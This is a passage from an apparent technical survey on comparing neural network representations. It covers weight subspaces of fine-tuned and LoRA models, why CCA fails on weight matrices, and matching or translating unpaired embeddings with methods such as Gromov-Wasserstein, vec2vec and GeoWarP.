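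As with the monkeys' reaches, splitting each dataset at random into two halves and measuring their overlap gives an estimate of the ceiling. The comparison between A and B should then also use half of each, so that every score is based on the same number of inputs. If the halves of A overlap by 0.45, the halves of B by 0.40, and half of A overlaps half of B by 0.38, the two datasets appear to occupy nearly the same directions, even though 0.38 looks low.

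## Comparing weight subspaces without any inputs

All the methods so far compare activations, so they need inputs. A researcher can also compare the trained weights directly, which requires no probe set or matched rows. But the coordinates of the weight matrices must match between the two networks.

### Directions in a weight matrix

Let a layer's weight matrix W, which maps an input vector x to Wx, have the singular value decomposition UΣVᵀ. The columns of V are directions in the layer's input space, and the columns of U are directions in its output space. Multiplying x by W scales its component along each column of V by the corresponding singular value and outputs the result along the corresponding column of U.

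For a fine-tuned model, it is often better to decompose the update ΔW (the new weight matrix minus the old one), because the pretrained weights are usually much larger than the update and would otherwise dominate the result.

To compare two models, a researcher can take the leading k columns of U (or of V) from each and compute the principal angles between the two subspaces these columns span, as for two datasets in one neuron space. For many models, the researcher can stack their matrices, find the k directions that best fit the stack, and check how well these directions reconstruct each model's matrix. If a few directions reconstruct every matrix well, the models share a weight subspace.

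A simpler score is the cosine between the two updates, with each flattened into a vector. This cosine can be zero even when the subspaces coincide. Let u₁ and u₂ be perpendicular unit vectors in the output space, and v₁ and v₂ perpendicular unit vectors in the input space. The updates u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ and u₁v₁ᵀ − u₂v₂ᵀ have the same input and output subspaces, so all their principal angles are zero. But their cosine is also zero, because the first terms contribute +1 to the inner product and the second terms contribute −1.

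### Low-rank adapters

Much of this research uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a fine-tuning method that Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021. LoRA freezes the pretrained matrix W₀ and trains two thin matrices, A and B, so that the layer's weights become W₀ + sBA, where s is a fixed scaling factor. The rank, r, is the number of rows in A and the number of columns in B. If the layer has 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs and r is 16, A and B together contain 131,072 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W₀. The trained pairs of A and B make up an adapter.

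According to *Backbone-Specific LoRA Geometry* (2026), the original LoRA paper compared the singular subspaces of the adapter matrix A across different ranks and random seeds on one pretrained model.

A and B are not unique, because (BR)(R⁻¹A) equals BA for any invertible matrix R. Replacing A with R⁻¹A keeps the span of its rows but changes the weight of each direction within that span. The leading few directions of A can therefore change while the model, the product BA and the leading directions of BA all stay the same.

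The starting values also matter. LoRA normally starts with a random A and with B equal to zero. If G is the gradient of the loss with respect to the full weight matrix, the first training step changes B in proportion to GAᵀ and leaves A alone, so the update is proportional to

GAᵀA

Its output directions come from G, which depends on the data and the loss, but its input directions lie in the span of A's random rows. Two runs that start from the same A will therefore have similar input directions whatever they learn, at least until A has changed a lot.

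### Six training methods on one model

Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026), in *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, used principal angles to test whether different training methods change a model in different ways. They trained rank-32 adapters on the attention layers of the language model Qwen3-4B, using solutions to maths problems that a larger model had written. They compared six methods:

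- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains on all the solutions.
- Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) trains only on the correct ones.
- RIFT weights each solution by its reward.
- DFT multiplies the loss on each token by the probability the model gives that token.
- Offline GRPO weights each solution by how its reward compares with those of other solutions to the same problem.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of a preferred and a rejected solution.

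The table compares the top ten output directions of each method with those of SFT. The angles are medians over 144 weight matrices.

| Method compared with SFT | Smallest principal angle | Largest principal angle |
|---|---|---|
| RFT | 6.7° | 36° |
| RIFT | 8.2° | 40° |
| Offline GRPO | 18.5° | 76° |
| DFT | 26.7° | 85° |
| DPO | 54.6° | 90° |

Nikolich and colleagues describe DPO's subspace as nearly orthogonal to the others. The cosine of about 0.06 between the whole updates fits that description, but the closest directions of DPO and SFT are 54.6 degrees apart, much closer than the roughly 83 degrees expected for two random ten-dimensional subspaces of a 2,560-dimensional space. The largest angle is weak evidence, because one unshared direction out of ten is enough to bring it to 90 degrees.

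The training objective may not be the only reason for DPO's large angles. DPO trained on about 1,800 pairs, while the other methods had about 75,000 solutions, and its learning rate was ten times lower. In a separate test, a tenfold change in the learning rate alone reduced the cosine between two SFT updates to about 0.55.

All the angles in the table come from a single seed, so every method started from the same random A. When Nikolich and colleagues repeated a method with a second seed, the cosine between the two updates was only 0.07 at the lowest learning rate and 0.36 at the highest. The strongest output direction still agreed almost perfectly across seeds (0.99), but the strongest input direction did not (0.07), as the formula GAᵀA predicts. The output angles in the table are therefore fairly trustworthy. The strongest input directions of most methods also agreed almost perfectly in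 the table, but much of that agreement probably comes from the shared random A.

The shared training text also matters. Online GRPO, which trains on solutions the model generates, had a cosine of only 0.025 with SFT, compared with roughly 0.74 for offline GRPO. The online run also had fewer steps and a lower learning rate, so the source of the solutions may not explain the whole difference.

### The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis

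A much larger study, *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* (Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues, December 2025), pooled the weights of over 1,200 models, including 500 LoRA adapters for the language model Mistral-7B, about 500 vision transformers and 50 LLaMA-3-8B models. It proposes that the weights of networks with the same architecture tend to end up in the same low-dimensional subspace in each layer, largely regardless of their initial values and the training data.

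They process each layer separately.

1. Stack the layer's weights from all the models. The weights must have the same shape and the same coordinates in the same order.
2. Choose one axis of the weight matrix, such as the layer's inputs, and list every weight vector that runs along it as a row of one long table.
3. Subtract the average row from every row.
4. Take the singular value decomposition and keep enough leading directions to explain a chosen share of the variance.
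5. Describe each model by the coordinates of its rows along those directions. To reconstruct the model, multiply the coordinates by the directions and add back the average row.

With one axis, this is ordinary principal component analysis. A second axis can be compressed the same way. Kaushik and colleagues analyse the adapter matrices A and B separately. The Mistral adapters have rank 16, so each table has 500 × 16 = 8,000 rows.

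They report that most of the information in these adapters lies in 16 or fewer directions in every layer. To test whether the directions apply to new tasks, they set aside the adapters for nine tasks, computed the directions from other adapters, and reconstructed the nine using only those directions. The table shows the Rouge-L score, which measures how closely the generated text matches a reference answer.

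| Adapters used to find the directions | Rouge-L on the nine unseen tasks |
|---|---|
| 50 | 55.8 |
| 150 | 66.1 |
| 250 | 71.9 |
| 450 | 72.3 |
| Original adapters, no reconstruction | 73.7 |

With 450 adapters, the reconstruction lost very little. As a control, Kaushik and colleagues also reconstructed adapters from the directions after the leading ones, and performance was far worse. This shows that the leading directions matter more than the later ones, which would be true of almost any stack with a few strong directions. It doesn't show that the adapters share more than one would expect by chance.

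The good reconstructions probably used many more than 16 directions. Kaushik and colleagues report that the shared directions and coordinates take up 19 times less storage than the 500 adapters. For a layer with 4,096 inputs, the A matrices contain 8,000 rows of 4,096 numbers, or about 32.8 million in total. Storing k directions and k coordinates per row takes 12,096k numbers. A 19-fold reduction therefore implies a k of about 140, whereas 16 directions would give a reduction of about 170-fold. This is an estimate from the published figures, and it assumes that the method compresses a single axis.

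### Shared directions that need no universal law

Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network already share its coordinate system and most of its weights. For example, the study's 50 LLaMA models are fine-tuned copies, and many of its 177 GPT-2 models come from one account and have almost identical names.

Subtracting the average row does not remove the pretrained matrix. If all 500 models were copies of one network, the stack would have the same variance curve as a single copy, and a 501st copy would fit the shared directions as well as the first 500 did. A steep variance curve for fine-tuned models may therefore mostly reflect the one matrix they started from. Subtracting the pretrained weights first would give a fairer test.

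Adapters avoid this problem because they contain only the update, but they may share their own initialization. If the 500 Mistral adapters all started from the same random A matrix, its 16 rows would give them up to 15 shared directions after centring, even before training. The B matrices start at zero, so a shared subspace there would be better evidence that training produced it. Repeating the analysis on adapters with known, different seeds would also help.

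Networks trained from scratch are a harder test, since they don't share pretrained weights and their neurons come in arbitrary order. Kaushik and colleagues analysed nine ResNet-50 image classifiers trained from random weights on different datasets, including faces, medical scans and digits. They reconstructed each of five models from directions found in the other eight. Using directions that captured 80% of the variance, the reconstructed models had an average accuracy of 77.9%, compared with 81.0% for the originals.

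In this test, however, each row of the table is a single convolution kernel, the small grid of weights that a filter applies to one input channel. A 3 × 3 kernel has nine numbers, one for each position in the grid, and the positions mean the same thing in every network. Reordering the neurons only reorders the rows, so the method works here without alignment. But the shared subspace is then part of a nine-dimensional space of filter shapes. Most convolutions in a ResNet-50 have 1 × 1 kernels, which are single numbers and can't be compressed this way. The result shows that independently trained networks use similar small filters, but not that they combine their neurons in similar ways.

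The paper's theory doesn't fill this gap. Its main theorem treats the task solutions as random draws from a distribution and bounds the error in estimating the k directions along which they vary most. The bound has one term that shrinks as 1/√T, where T is the number of tasks, and another that reflects how imperfectly each model has learned its task. Both terms are divided by the difference between the kth and (k+1)th largest variances.

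Any distribution with such a gap has a top k-dimensional subspace, even if that subspace accounts for little of the variance. For example, if the variance is 2 along one direction and 1 along each of 999 others, the theorem applies with k = 1, but the top direction accounts for only 0.2% of the total. Kaushik and colleagues point out that the theorem concerns estimation and does not imply that a low-rank shared subspace exists, a question they leave to the experiments.

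They also note that no current method can compare the subspaces of models with different architectures, so "universal" means shared, layer by layer, among models with the same architecture.

### Independent measurements

Brüel Gabrielsson, Zhu and colleagues (2024), who trained the Mistral adapters, had already looked for a shared basis. *Compress then Serve* approximates each complete update BᵢAᵢ by UΣᵢVᵀ, where all adapters share U and V and only the small matrix Σᵢ differs. Working with the product avoids the ambiguity of A and B. The reconstruction error was generally large, but clearly smaller than for random adapters, so the real adapters have something in common.

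Adapters reconstructed with an error of around 60% performed as well as the originals, and sometimes slightly better. A good Rouge-L score after reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that the weights lie in the subspace. Brüel Gabrielsson and colleagues also found that, with 100 or more adapters, grouping them into clusters, each with its own basis, worked better than using a single basis for all.

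The most direct test so far is *LoRASpace* (Sathiyalogeswaran, De Silva and colleagues, 2026), which stacked the adapters in several public collections and counted the directions needed to preserve 99% of the squared weights. If no two adapters shared a direction, this number would be close to the sum of their ranks.

| Collection | Adapters | Sum of ranks | Directions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5, related language tasks | 48 | 768 | 474 |
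| LLaMA-2-7B, deliberately varied tasks | 48 | 384 | 368 |
| SDXL, image styles | 17 | 1,792 | 819 |

They then compared these counts with random adapters whose singular values matched the real ones. The related language tasks needed about 30% fewer directions than the random adapters, so they share more than chance would produce. The varied tasks and the image styles needed no fewer than the random adapters, even though the image styles needed less than half the sum of their ranks. In most layers of the image model, the ranks add up to more than the width of the layer, so the directions can't all be independent. The Mistral study has the same problem, since 8,000 rows in a 4,096-dimensional space must overlap a great deal.

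The 368 directions for varied tasks don't directly contradict the 16 for Mistral, because preserving 99% is stricter than preserving "most" of the information. But the 368 result does show that diverse adapters for one model can overlap no more than they would by chance.

*Mostly Reading* (2026) found a similar result in 150 adapters, each trained on a different document. The average cosine over all 11,175 pairs was 0.0066, with a standard deviation of 0.0012. That average is far above the random level, but the adapters are still nearly orthogonal. Document similarity explained only about 1.5% of the variation in overlap.

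Updates can share a subspace and still have cosines near zero, as the example with u₁ and u₂ showed, but the small spread of the cosines makes a low-dimensional shared subspace unlikely. If all the updates used the same 16 input and 16 output directions with unrelated coefficients, their cosines in any one weight matrix would vary by about 1/16. Averaged over, say, 200 matrices, they would still vary by about 0.004, more than three times the observed spread.

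The choice of pretrained model matters most. *LoRA Superposition across Pretrained Models* (2026) reports an average absolute cosine of 0.0013 between adapters trained on different pretrained models, compared with 0.424 between adapters trained on the same model and task with different seeds. The first figure is about six times what would be expected by chance, but it is small enough to suggest that each pretrained model has its own coordinate system.

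Wang, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should treat trained weights as a kind of data and learn to generate them. A universal subspace would make this easier, but they call the evidence for one "still preliminary". The results better fit the narrower hypothesis in *Shared LoRA Subspaces for almost Strict Continual Learning* (2026) that adapters of one pretrained model share a subspace when their tasks and modalities are similar.

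### Why CCA fails on weight matrices

CCA can be applied to weights, with each neuron's weight vector as a column. However, *DOCS* (Min and Wang, 2025) proves that this gives the same score for any two square orthogonal matrices, whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors. Many networks start training with orthogonal weights, and the weights may stay close to orthogonal afterwards.

The proof is short. If X and Y are n × n orthogonal matrices, their columns are already orthonormal bases, so the canonical correlations are the singular values of YᵀX. This product is also orthogonal, because

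(YᵀX)ᵀ(YᵀX) = XᵀYYᵀX = XᵀX = I

All its singular values are therefore 1, so the CCA score is 1. SVCCA without truncation gives 1 for the same reason. Linear CKA gives n/(√n × √n), which is also 1.

CCA gives any two invertible n × n matrices a score of 1, even if they aren't orthogonal. This is the problem of too few inputs again, because the rows now stand for the layer's input coordinates, and there are only as many of those as there are neurons.

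Min and Wang's own index, DOCS, measures whether individual neurons have similar weights. For each column of one matrix, it finds the highest absolute cosine with any column of the other. It then fits a Gumbel distribution, a standard distribution for maximum values, to these cosines and uses the distribution's location parameter as a summary. It does the same in the other direction and averages the two results. For the 2 × 2 identity matrix and a 45-degree rotation matrix, CCA gives 1, but every neuron's best cosine is 0.71.

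DOCS does not depend on the order of the neurons, but each entry in a column is the weight on a particular input, so the inputs must be in the same order in both matrices. Min and Wang mostly compare layers within one transformer, where many weight matrices take their input from the same residual stream. They found that neighbouring layers tend to have similar weights, with layers 7 to 12 of Llama 3.1 8B forming a cluster. Comparing two separately trained transformers would require aligning their residual streams first.

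### What weights leave out

Weights show what a layer would do with any input, but not which inputs it receives. Suppose a layer has singular values of 10 and 1. If its inputs have a standard deviation of 0.1 along the first input direction and 10 along the second, the outputs have standard deviations of 1 and 10. The second direction therefore has ten times the effect of the first, despite its smaller singular value. An update has no effect if its input directions are perpendicular to every input the layer receives. If two models both have such updates, the updates could be at 90 degrees to each other and the models could still behave identically.

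Different weights can also compute the same function, most simply when the neurons are ordered differently. Even with the same neuron order, fine-tuned copies can differ in weights but perform equally well. Nikolich and colleagues interpolated between two seeds' updates, which had low cosine similarity, and the loss rose by only 0.004 at the midpoint. Models between the two fine-tuned models therefore work about as well on the tested problems, though the two may still answer some questions differently.

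Similar activations don't imply similar weights. Min and Wang point out that the residual stream carries much of a layer's input through unchanged, so two layers can have similar outputs even if their weights have little in common.

Fine-tuned copies of one model can process the same text, so researchers can check a weight comparison against activations with matched rows. Nikolich and colleagues did this with linear CKA on 100 maths problems. The CKA between SFT and RIFT, which had small principal angles between them, was above 0.99 in every layer. DPO's CKA with DFT and with offline GRPO was about 0.93 in the early layers but only about 0.45 from layer 25 onwards.

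## Comparing representations when neither inputs nor neurons match

One laboratory might release activations from a photograph classifier and another might release activations from a satellite-image classifier, when neither network can be rerun. The two activation matrices then have no matching rows or columns, so there is no common space in which to measure principal angles. A researcher can still compare the shapes of the two point clouds.

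### What reordering and rotation leave unchanged

Reordering the inputs and rotating neuron space turns an activation matrix X into PXQ, where P is a permutation matrix and Q is a rotation. The distances between the inputs' activation vectors stay the same, but their order in the distance table changes. These distances determine the centred activations up to a rotation or reflection. Any score of centred activations that ignores input order, rotations and reflections can therefore depend only on the distance table, and not on which input each row and column represents.

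CCA ignores every invertible linear transformation of the neurons, not just rotations. These transformations include whitening, which would remove much of the shape of each layer's activations. Most of the methods below therefore treat the relative amounts of variation along different directions as meaningful, as CKA does.

### Spectra and effective dimension

The covariance spectrum is the list of variances along a layer's principal directions, from largest to smallest. Neither P nor Q changes it. Dividing each variance by the total lets us compare layers whose activations differ in scale. The effective dimension summarizes the list in one number.

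Two layers can have the same spectrum and still encode different things. If we swap the rows for dog and truck in layer A from the four-photograph example, the main direction still accounts for 80% of the variance, and the effective dimension is still 1.47. But the direction that separated the animals from the vehicles now groups the cat with the truck and the dog with the car.

The spectrum also does not capture much of a cloud's shape. Points spread evenly around a circle can have the same variance in every direction as points in a round, bell-shaped cloud. *The Shape of Data* (Tsitsulin, Munkhoeva and colleagues, 2019) gives a stronger example of this problem, in which two distributions have different structures but the same first three moments, including the mean and the covariance.

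Effective dimension depends on the number of inputs too. If D is the true value and the activations follow a bell-shaped distribution, n inputs give an estimate of roughly

1/(1/D + 1/n)

A layer of 1,000 uncorrelated neurons with equal variance has an effective dimension of 1,000, but estimating it from 1,000 inputs gives about 500, and from 10,000 inputs about 909. Using the same number of inputs for both networks prevents a difference in dataset size from being mistaken for a difference between the networks.

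### Heat traces

Tsitsulin and colleagues designed the multi-scale intrinsic distance to capture more of the shape, both locally and globally. It is based on how heat would spread through each cloud.

1. Link each point to its five nearest neighbours, which gives a graph.
2. Compute the eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂ and so on of the graph's normalised Laplacian, a matrix that describes how heat flows along the links.
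3. Calculate the heat trace h(t) = e^(−λ₁t) + e^(−λ₂t) + … for times t between 0.1 and 10.
4. Take the largest value over t of e^(−2(t + 1/t)) × |h_X(t) − h_Y(t)|.

At small t the heat has barely moved, so the trace reflects local structure. At large t the trace approaches the number of separate pieces in the graph. For example, four points linked in a ring have eigenvalues 0, 1, 1 and 2, while two separate linked pairs have eigenvalues 0, 0, 2 and 2. The difference between their heat traces is (1 − e^(−t))², which grows from 0 towards 1 as t increases because the ring is one piece and the pairs form two.

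The score is a lower bound on a more complete distance between the clouds, so a low score doesn't prove that they have the same shape. For example, a star in which one point is linked to three others has the same eigenvalues as the ring, so their heat traces are identical at every t and their score is zero.

Tsitsulin and colleagues used the method to compare word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent words) from Wikipedia in 16 languages, without matching the vocabularies. Related languages, such as the Slavic ones, had similar embeddings. They also found that as an image classifier, VGG-16, was trained, its 512-neuron last layer became more similar to that of a fully trained VGG-16 and to the 64-neuron last layer of ResNet-20, a much smaller network.

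They suggest that the two architectures end up with similar structures. But a good classifier usually gathers the images of each class into a cluster, and the heat trace is sensitive to the number of clusters. A satellite-image classifier with the same number of classes might therefore look just as similar to VGG-16. Comparing VGG-16 with a network trained on unrelated images would test this.

*Log-Euclidean Signatures for Intrinsic Distances Between Unaligned Datasets* (2022) also uses heat diffusion, but compares the matrices that describe the diffusion using a metric designed for such matrices. Its output is again a lower bound on the distance.

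### Matching points by their internal distances

Instead of summarising each cloud separately, a researcher can look for the matching between inputs that best preserves the distances within each network. This is the Gromov-Wasserstein problem. Let D_X(i, k) be the distance between inputs i and k in the first network, and D_Y(j, l) the distance between inputs j and l in the second. The cost of a matching T is the sum, over all i, j, k and l, of

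(D_X(i, k) − D_Y(j, l))² T_ij T_kl

T_ij is the share of the total weight that links input i to input j. Each row of T sums to 1/n_X and each column to 1/n_Y, so the two sets may differ in size. The Gromov-Wasserstein distance is based on the lowest cost over all such T.

In this example, each network has one neuron, and both neurons have the responses −3, −1, 1 and 3. The table shows four ways to pair the second network's responses with the first's, which stay in this order.

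| Second network's order | Gromov-Wasserstein cost | Canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|
| −3, −1, 1, 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 3, 1, −1, −3 | 0 | 1 |
| −1, −3, 1, 3 | 2 | 0.8 |
| 1, −3, 3, −1 | 6 | 0 |

The true order and its reversal both match the distances exactly, because reversing a row of points doesn't change the distances between them. If both neurons respond to an animal's size, the reversal pairs the mouse with the elephant. The distances alone can't reveal this mistake, but one known pair, such as the two responses of −3, rules it out. An exact match also doesn't show that the neurons respond to the same property, since one could respond to the size of animals and the other to the number of wheels on vehicles.

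Shrestha, Timilsina and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment*, treat this ambiguity more generally. They consider a map between two datasets when all we know is that it turns the first distribution into the second. If the data are bell-shaped around a mean μ, replacing x with 2μ − x leaves the distribution unchanged, so the true map and its mirror image fit equally well. They cite results showing that such ambiguities exist for all continuous distributions under mild conditions.

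They also prove that one known pair is enough to identify the true map if the map is sparse in a particular way. For every input coordinate, there must be a group of output coordinates whose only shared input is that coordinate. This is plausible for images in which each pixel affects only its surroundings, but it seems less plausible for hidden layers, where a neuron in one network may correspond to a mixture of many neurons in another.

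Matching by distances has nevertheless worked on some real data. *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences* (2023) compared people's similarity ratings for pairs of colours with those of the language model GPT-4. The matching procedure didn't use the colour names, but it paired many colours correctly. The search often stopped at a matching that was only locally optimal, and the matchings that preserved the distances better tended to be more accurate.

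### CCA with an unknown order of inputs

Ben-Ari, Talmon and Shaham (2026), in *Unpaired Canonical Correlation Analysis*, apply the same idea to CCA. They assume that the rows of one matrix correspond to those of the other in an unknown order P, and look for the order that gives the highest correlations. If X and Y are whitened, the canonical correlations are the singular values of XᵀPY. Maximising their sum is very hard, so Ben-Ari and colleagues maximise the sum of their squares, which equals

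tr(XXᵀ P YYᵀ Pᵀ)

This compares the table of inner products in one network with the reordered table in the other. Up to a constant, it equals linear CKA on the whitened layers, so finding the best order for CCA means finding the best order for CKA. To make the search manageable, Ben-Ari and colleagues group each dataset into clusters, match the cluster centres, and run ordinary CCA on the matched centres.

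A search over orderings can produce high correlations between unrelated layers, so these correlations are not evidence of similarity. Ben-Ari and colleagues avoided this problem by testing the resulting directions on true pairs withheld from the method. Across six combinations of datasets, including images with captions and handwritten digits, the top two directions often correlated almost as strongly as those from paired CCA.

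The method assumes that the true order gives the highest correlations. In support, Ben-Ari and colleagues showed that shuffling the true pairs in a set of 8,000 captioned images lowered the objective. This shows that the true order scores higher than random orders, but not that it scores higher than every order the search considers. Whitening also makes matching harder when the data are Gaussian, because the whitened data have the same distribution in every direction. The matching can then use only chance differences between the samples.

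### Blind matching of images and words

Comparing class averages across two datasets requires knowing which classes correspond, and labels don't always show this. Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, tried to match classes using only the geometry of their representations. For each class, they averaged a vision model's representations of its images and, separately, a language model's representations of several phrases naming it. They then searched for the matching with the lowest Gromov-Wasserstein cost.

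With ten classes, guessing gets 10% of the matches right. Most combinations of models did better, and the vision model DINOv2 reached 80% on CIFAR-10 and 100% on CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes. Accuracy depended heavily on the solver. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, two standard solvers that stop at local optima averaged 34% and 38%, while the two that always found the global optimum reached 100%.

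For larger problems, they selected subsets of classes from ImageNet-100 and CIFAR-100, and accurately matched many subsets of fewer than 40 classes. Because they used the true matches to choose the subsets, this shows that well-aligned subsets exist, but not that a researcher could find them without labels. The solver's running time also grows with the fifth power of the number of classes.

They then removed the image labels as well. They divided the CIFAR-10 images into ten clusters and matched the cluster centres to the class names. The best combination of models labelled 51.1% of the images correctly, and the others labelled between 27% and 45% correctly.

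Distances in a vision model and a language model may not be on the same scale. *RankAlign* (2026) therefore matches classes by the order of their similarities rather than the numerical values. For example, it uses whether cats are closer to dogs than to aeroplanes.

### Translating embeddings without pairs

A translator can convert representations of new inputs, whereas a matching covers only the inputs it was built from. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained such a translator, called vec2vec, between text embedding models. For each pair of models, they used two separate sets of a million passages from the Natural Questions collection, so no text in the training data was embedded by both models.

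The translator converts each embedding into a shared intermediate form and from there into the other model's space. Training combines four requirements:

- A second network, trained to tell translated embeddings from real ones, should fail to do so.
- An embedding converted to the intermediate form and back should be unchanged.
- So should an embedding translated into the other space and back.
- Translation should preserve the similarities between embeddings.

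When Jha and colleagues tested the removal of individual requirements, the translator failed completely each time.

To test the translator, they gave both models the same new texts and checked whether each translated embedding was closest to the other model's embedding of the same text. The table covers models built on different pretrained networks. Related models were often compatible even without a translator.

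| Test texts | Number of candidates | Correct text ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 8,192 | 82–100% |
| Tweets | 800 | 53–100% |
| Medical records | 8,192 | 1–60% |

The translator had not trained on tweets or medical records, which makes its results for tweets impressive. Its results for medical records were weaker but still mostly far above chance. Translation to and from CLIP, a model trained on both images and text, was less reliable, with accuracies from 0% to 72%.

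Training was also unstable. Only 3 of 15 runs reached 80% accuracy within the time allowed for two unrelated models, while 14 of 15 did for two related models. Jha and colleagues report the best of several runs, but a researcher without paired texts would have trouble telling which run was best.

A later method, *mini-vec2vec* (2025), uses linear maps instead. In *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026) compared both methods with their own, GeoWarP, on ten pairs of text models. The average share of candidates that were closer to a translated embedding than its true match was 0.41 for vec2vec, 0.0003 for mini-vec2vec and 0.0000 for GeoWarP, where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The average for vec2vec can be poor even though its best runs are good, because failed runs pull it towards 0.5.

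### From text to images

GeoWarP can also connect a vision model to a language model. It divides each cloud into 30 clusters and finds the matching between the cluster centres that maximises linear CKA. It repeats this with 30 random samples and combines the results into a rough first guess. It then alternates between pairing images with texts under the current rotation and finding the best rotation for those pairs.

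In tests on MS COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, with seven vision models and three language models, GeoWarP placed an average of 15.4% of the captions closer to an image than its own caption. The figure was 22.3% for mini-vec2vec, about 50% for vec2vec, and 0.06% for CLIP, which had trained on 400 million image-caption pairs. GeoWarP therefore recovers broad categories and types of scene, but usually not the exact caption.

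Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues also fitted the map with photographs from MS COCO and captions from a different dataset, Stanford Paragraph Captions. No photograph had a caption in the other set, but the error rose only to 23.6%. Much of the increase came from one way of representing the long captions, which also did badly when the images and captions came from the same dataset. The images and captions can evidently come from different datasets, although both datasets here contain everyday photographs or descriptions of them.

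The method works best when the two representations already have similar geometry. Across pairs of data types from seven fields, including medicine, chemistry and astronomy, linear CKA explained 69% of the variation in the method's error. But CKA requires matched inputs, so someone with only unpaired data can't use it to predict whether the method will work. Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues describe reliable prediction from unpaired data as an open problem.

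In *From Pairwise to Collective*, Yin, Mao and colleagues (2026) made the fitting more reliable by using many models at once. All the vision models can process the same images, so their rows match exactly, as do the language models' rows when they process the same texts. They concatenated the vision models' features and reduced them to 768 dimensions, did the same for the language models, and fitted a single map between the two combined spaces. The images and texts came from separate halves of MS COCO, so no image had its caption among the texts.

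They counted a fit as a failure if more than 5% of captions landed closer than the true one. Fitting each pair of models separately failed in 68 of 105 cases, and the combined approach failed in none. Its average error was 1%, compared with 14.6% for separate fitting. With English and Chinese sentences from separate halves of a collection of talks, the combined approach ranked the correct translation first 89.5% of the time, close to the 92.9% for a map fitted to true pairs.

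The failures of the separate fits had two causes. In 44 of the 48 milder failures, the combined map scored higher on the method's own objective than the map the search had found, so a better search would have helped. In 15 of the 17 failures near chance level, the wrong map scored higher, which is a problem with the objective that better searching can't fix.

The combined approach failed in the same way on radiology images with captions and on molecules with descriptions. Its errors were 51% and 52%, compared with 15% and 6% for maps fitted to true pairs. It also failed when refitted on two smaller collections of photographs with detailed captions.

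Yin and colleagues propose a check that needs no true pairs. They fit maps between other models and count how often these maps lead to the same matches as the map being checked. On MS COCO, this separated good maps from bad ones better than the objective did. But a threshold chosen on MS COCO wrongly flagged 13 of 20 successful maps on another collection, so the check is better for ranking maps than for deciding whether a given map is good.

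### When a few pairs are known

A handful of known pairs is far too few for ordinary CCA, but it can be much more useful to methods that also use the geometry of the unpaired inputs.

Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues tested this with one vision model and one language model on MS COCO. With up to 20 known pairs, GeoWarP's error was 14 to 28 times lower than the best competing method's. With 100 pairs it was 3.2 times lower, and with 1,000 a simple rotation fitted to the pairs did nearly as well as GeoWarP. All but one of the competing methods needed between 100 and 500 pairs to match GeoWarP's result with no pairs, and the remaining method never matched it.

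*Latent Functional Maps* (Fumero, Maiorca and colleagues, 2024) matches patterns over the inputs instead of individual inputs. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) describes the main steps. For each network, the method builds a graph linking every input to its nearest neighbours, then computes the leading eigenvectors of the graph's Laplacian. These eigenvectors are smooth patterns over the inputs, such as one that is high at one end of the cloud of representations and low at the other. A small matrix C then maps combinations of patterns in one network to combinations in the other.

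Known pairs of inputs help to determine the matrix C. Suppose a cat photograph shown to the first network is known to match a cat drawing shown to the second. The distances from the photograph to every input in the first network form a pattern, and C should turn it into the pattern of distances from the drawing in the second network. With 50 patterns per network, C has only 50 × 50 = 2,500 entries, however many inputs there are.

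Even one known pair helps, as the example of four points at −3, −1, 1 and 3 shows. Linking neighbours gives a chain with four patterns, and reversing the chain flips the signs of two of them. Without a known pair, either choice of signs fits equally well. Pairing the two points at −3, one from each set, determines the signs.

CCA can use unpaired inputs, because only its cross-covariance requires pairs. *Inference for Directions in Canonical Correlation Analysis with Partially Paired Data* (2026) estimates the within-layer covariances from all the inputs and the cross-covariance from the pairs. Its method is designed to test hypotheses about the canonical directions and requires more pairs than dimensions, so it suits studies with a moderate number of pairs and many unpaired inputs.

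### Is the difference due to the network or the data?

If network A has processed dataset P and network B has processed dataset Q, a difference in the shape of their representations may come from the networks, the data or both. We can't determine which from the two shapes alone, even with a perfect measure of shape. The invented effective dimensions below show how misleading two such measurements can be.

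| | P: photographs | Q: satellite images |
|---|---|---|
| Network A | 60 | 30 |
| Network B | 40 | 35 |

A researcher who has measured only network A on dataset P and network B on dataset Q sees a drop from 60 to 35. If they also measure A on Q, the drop seems to come from the data, because changing the dataset lowers the result from 60 to 30 and changing the network then raises it to 35. If they measure B on P instead, the drop seems to come mostly from the network, because changing the network lowers the result from 60 to 40 and changing the dataset then lowers it only to 35.

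Both calculations are correct, but their results differ because the effect of the network depends on the dataset. B is 20 below A on photographs and 5 above it on satellite images.

| Available measurements | What a researcher can separate |
|---|---|
| A on P, B on Q | Nothing beyond the total difference |
| A on P, B on Q, A on Q | The effect of the data on A, and of the network on Q |
| A on P, B on Q, B on P | The effect of the network on P, and of the data on B |
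| All four | Both effects in both settings, and whether one depends on the other |

One could estimate the fourth measurement from the other three by assuming that the two effects add up, but this would give 65 for B on P instead of 40.

Testing ten random seeds of A on photographs and ten of B on satellite images would show how much the results vary between training runs, but not whether a difference between A and B comes from the type of network or the dataset. The same limitation applies to Gromov-Wasserstein costs and translation errors. If both networks can be rerun, running each on both probe sets measures all four combinations and also provides matched rows.

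Even a complete table covers only P and Q. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) warns that features often occur together in natural data, so models that rely on different features can look more aligned than they are. It recommends adding controlled inputs that separate these features and inputs designed to make the models disagree.

### Which methods assume the same underlying distribution

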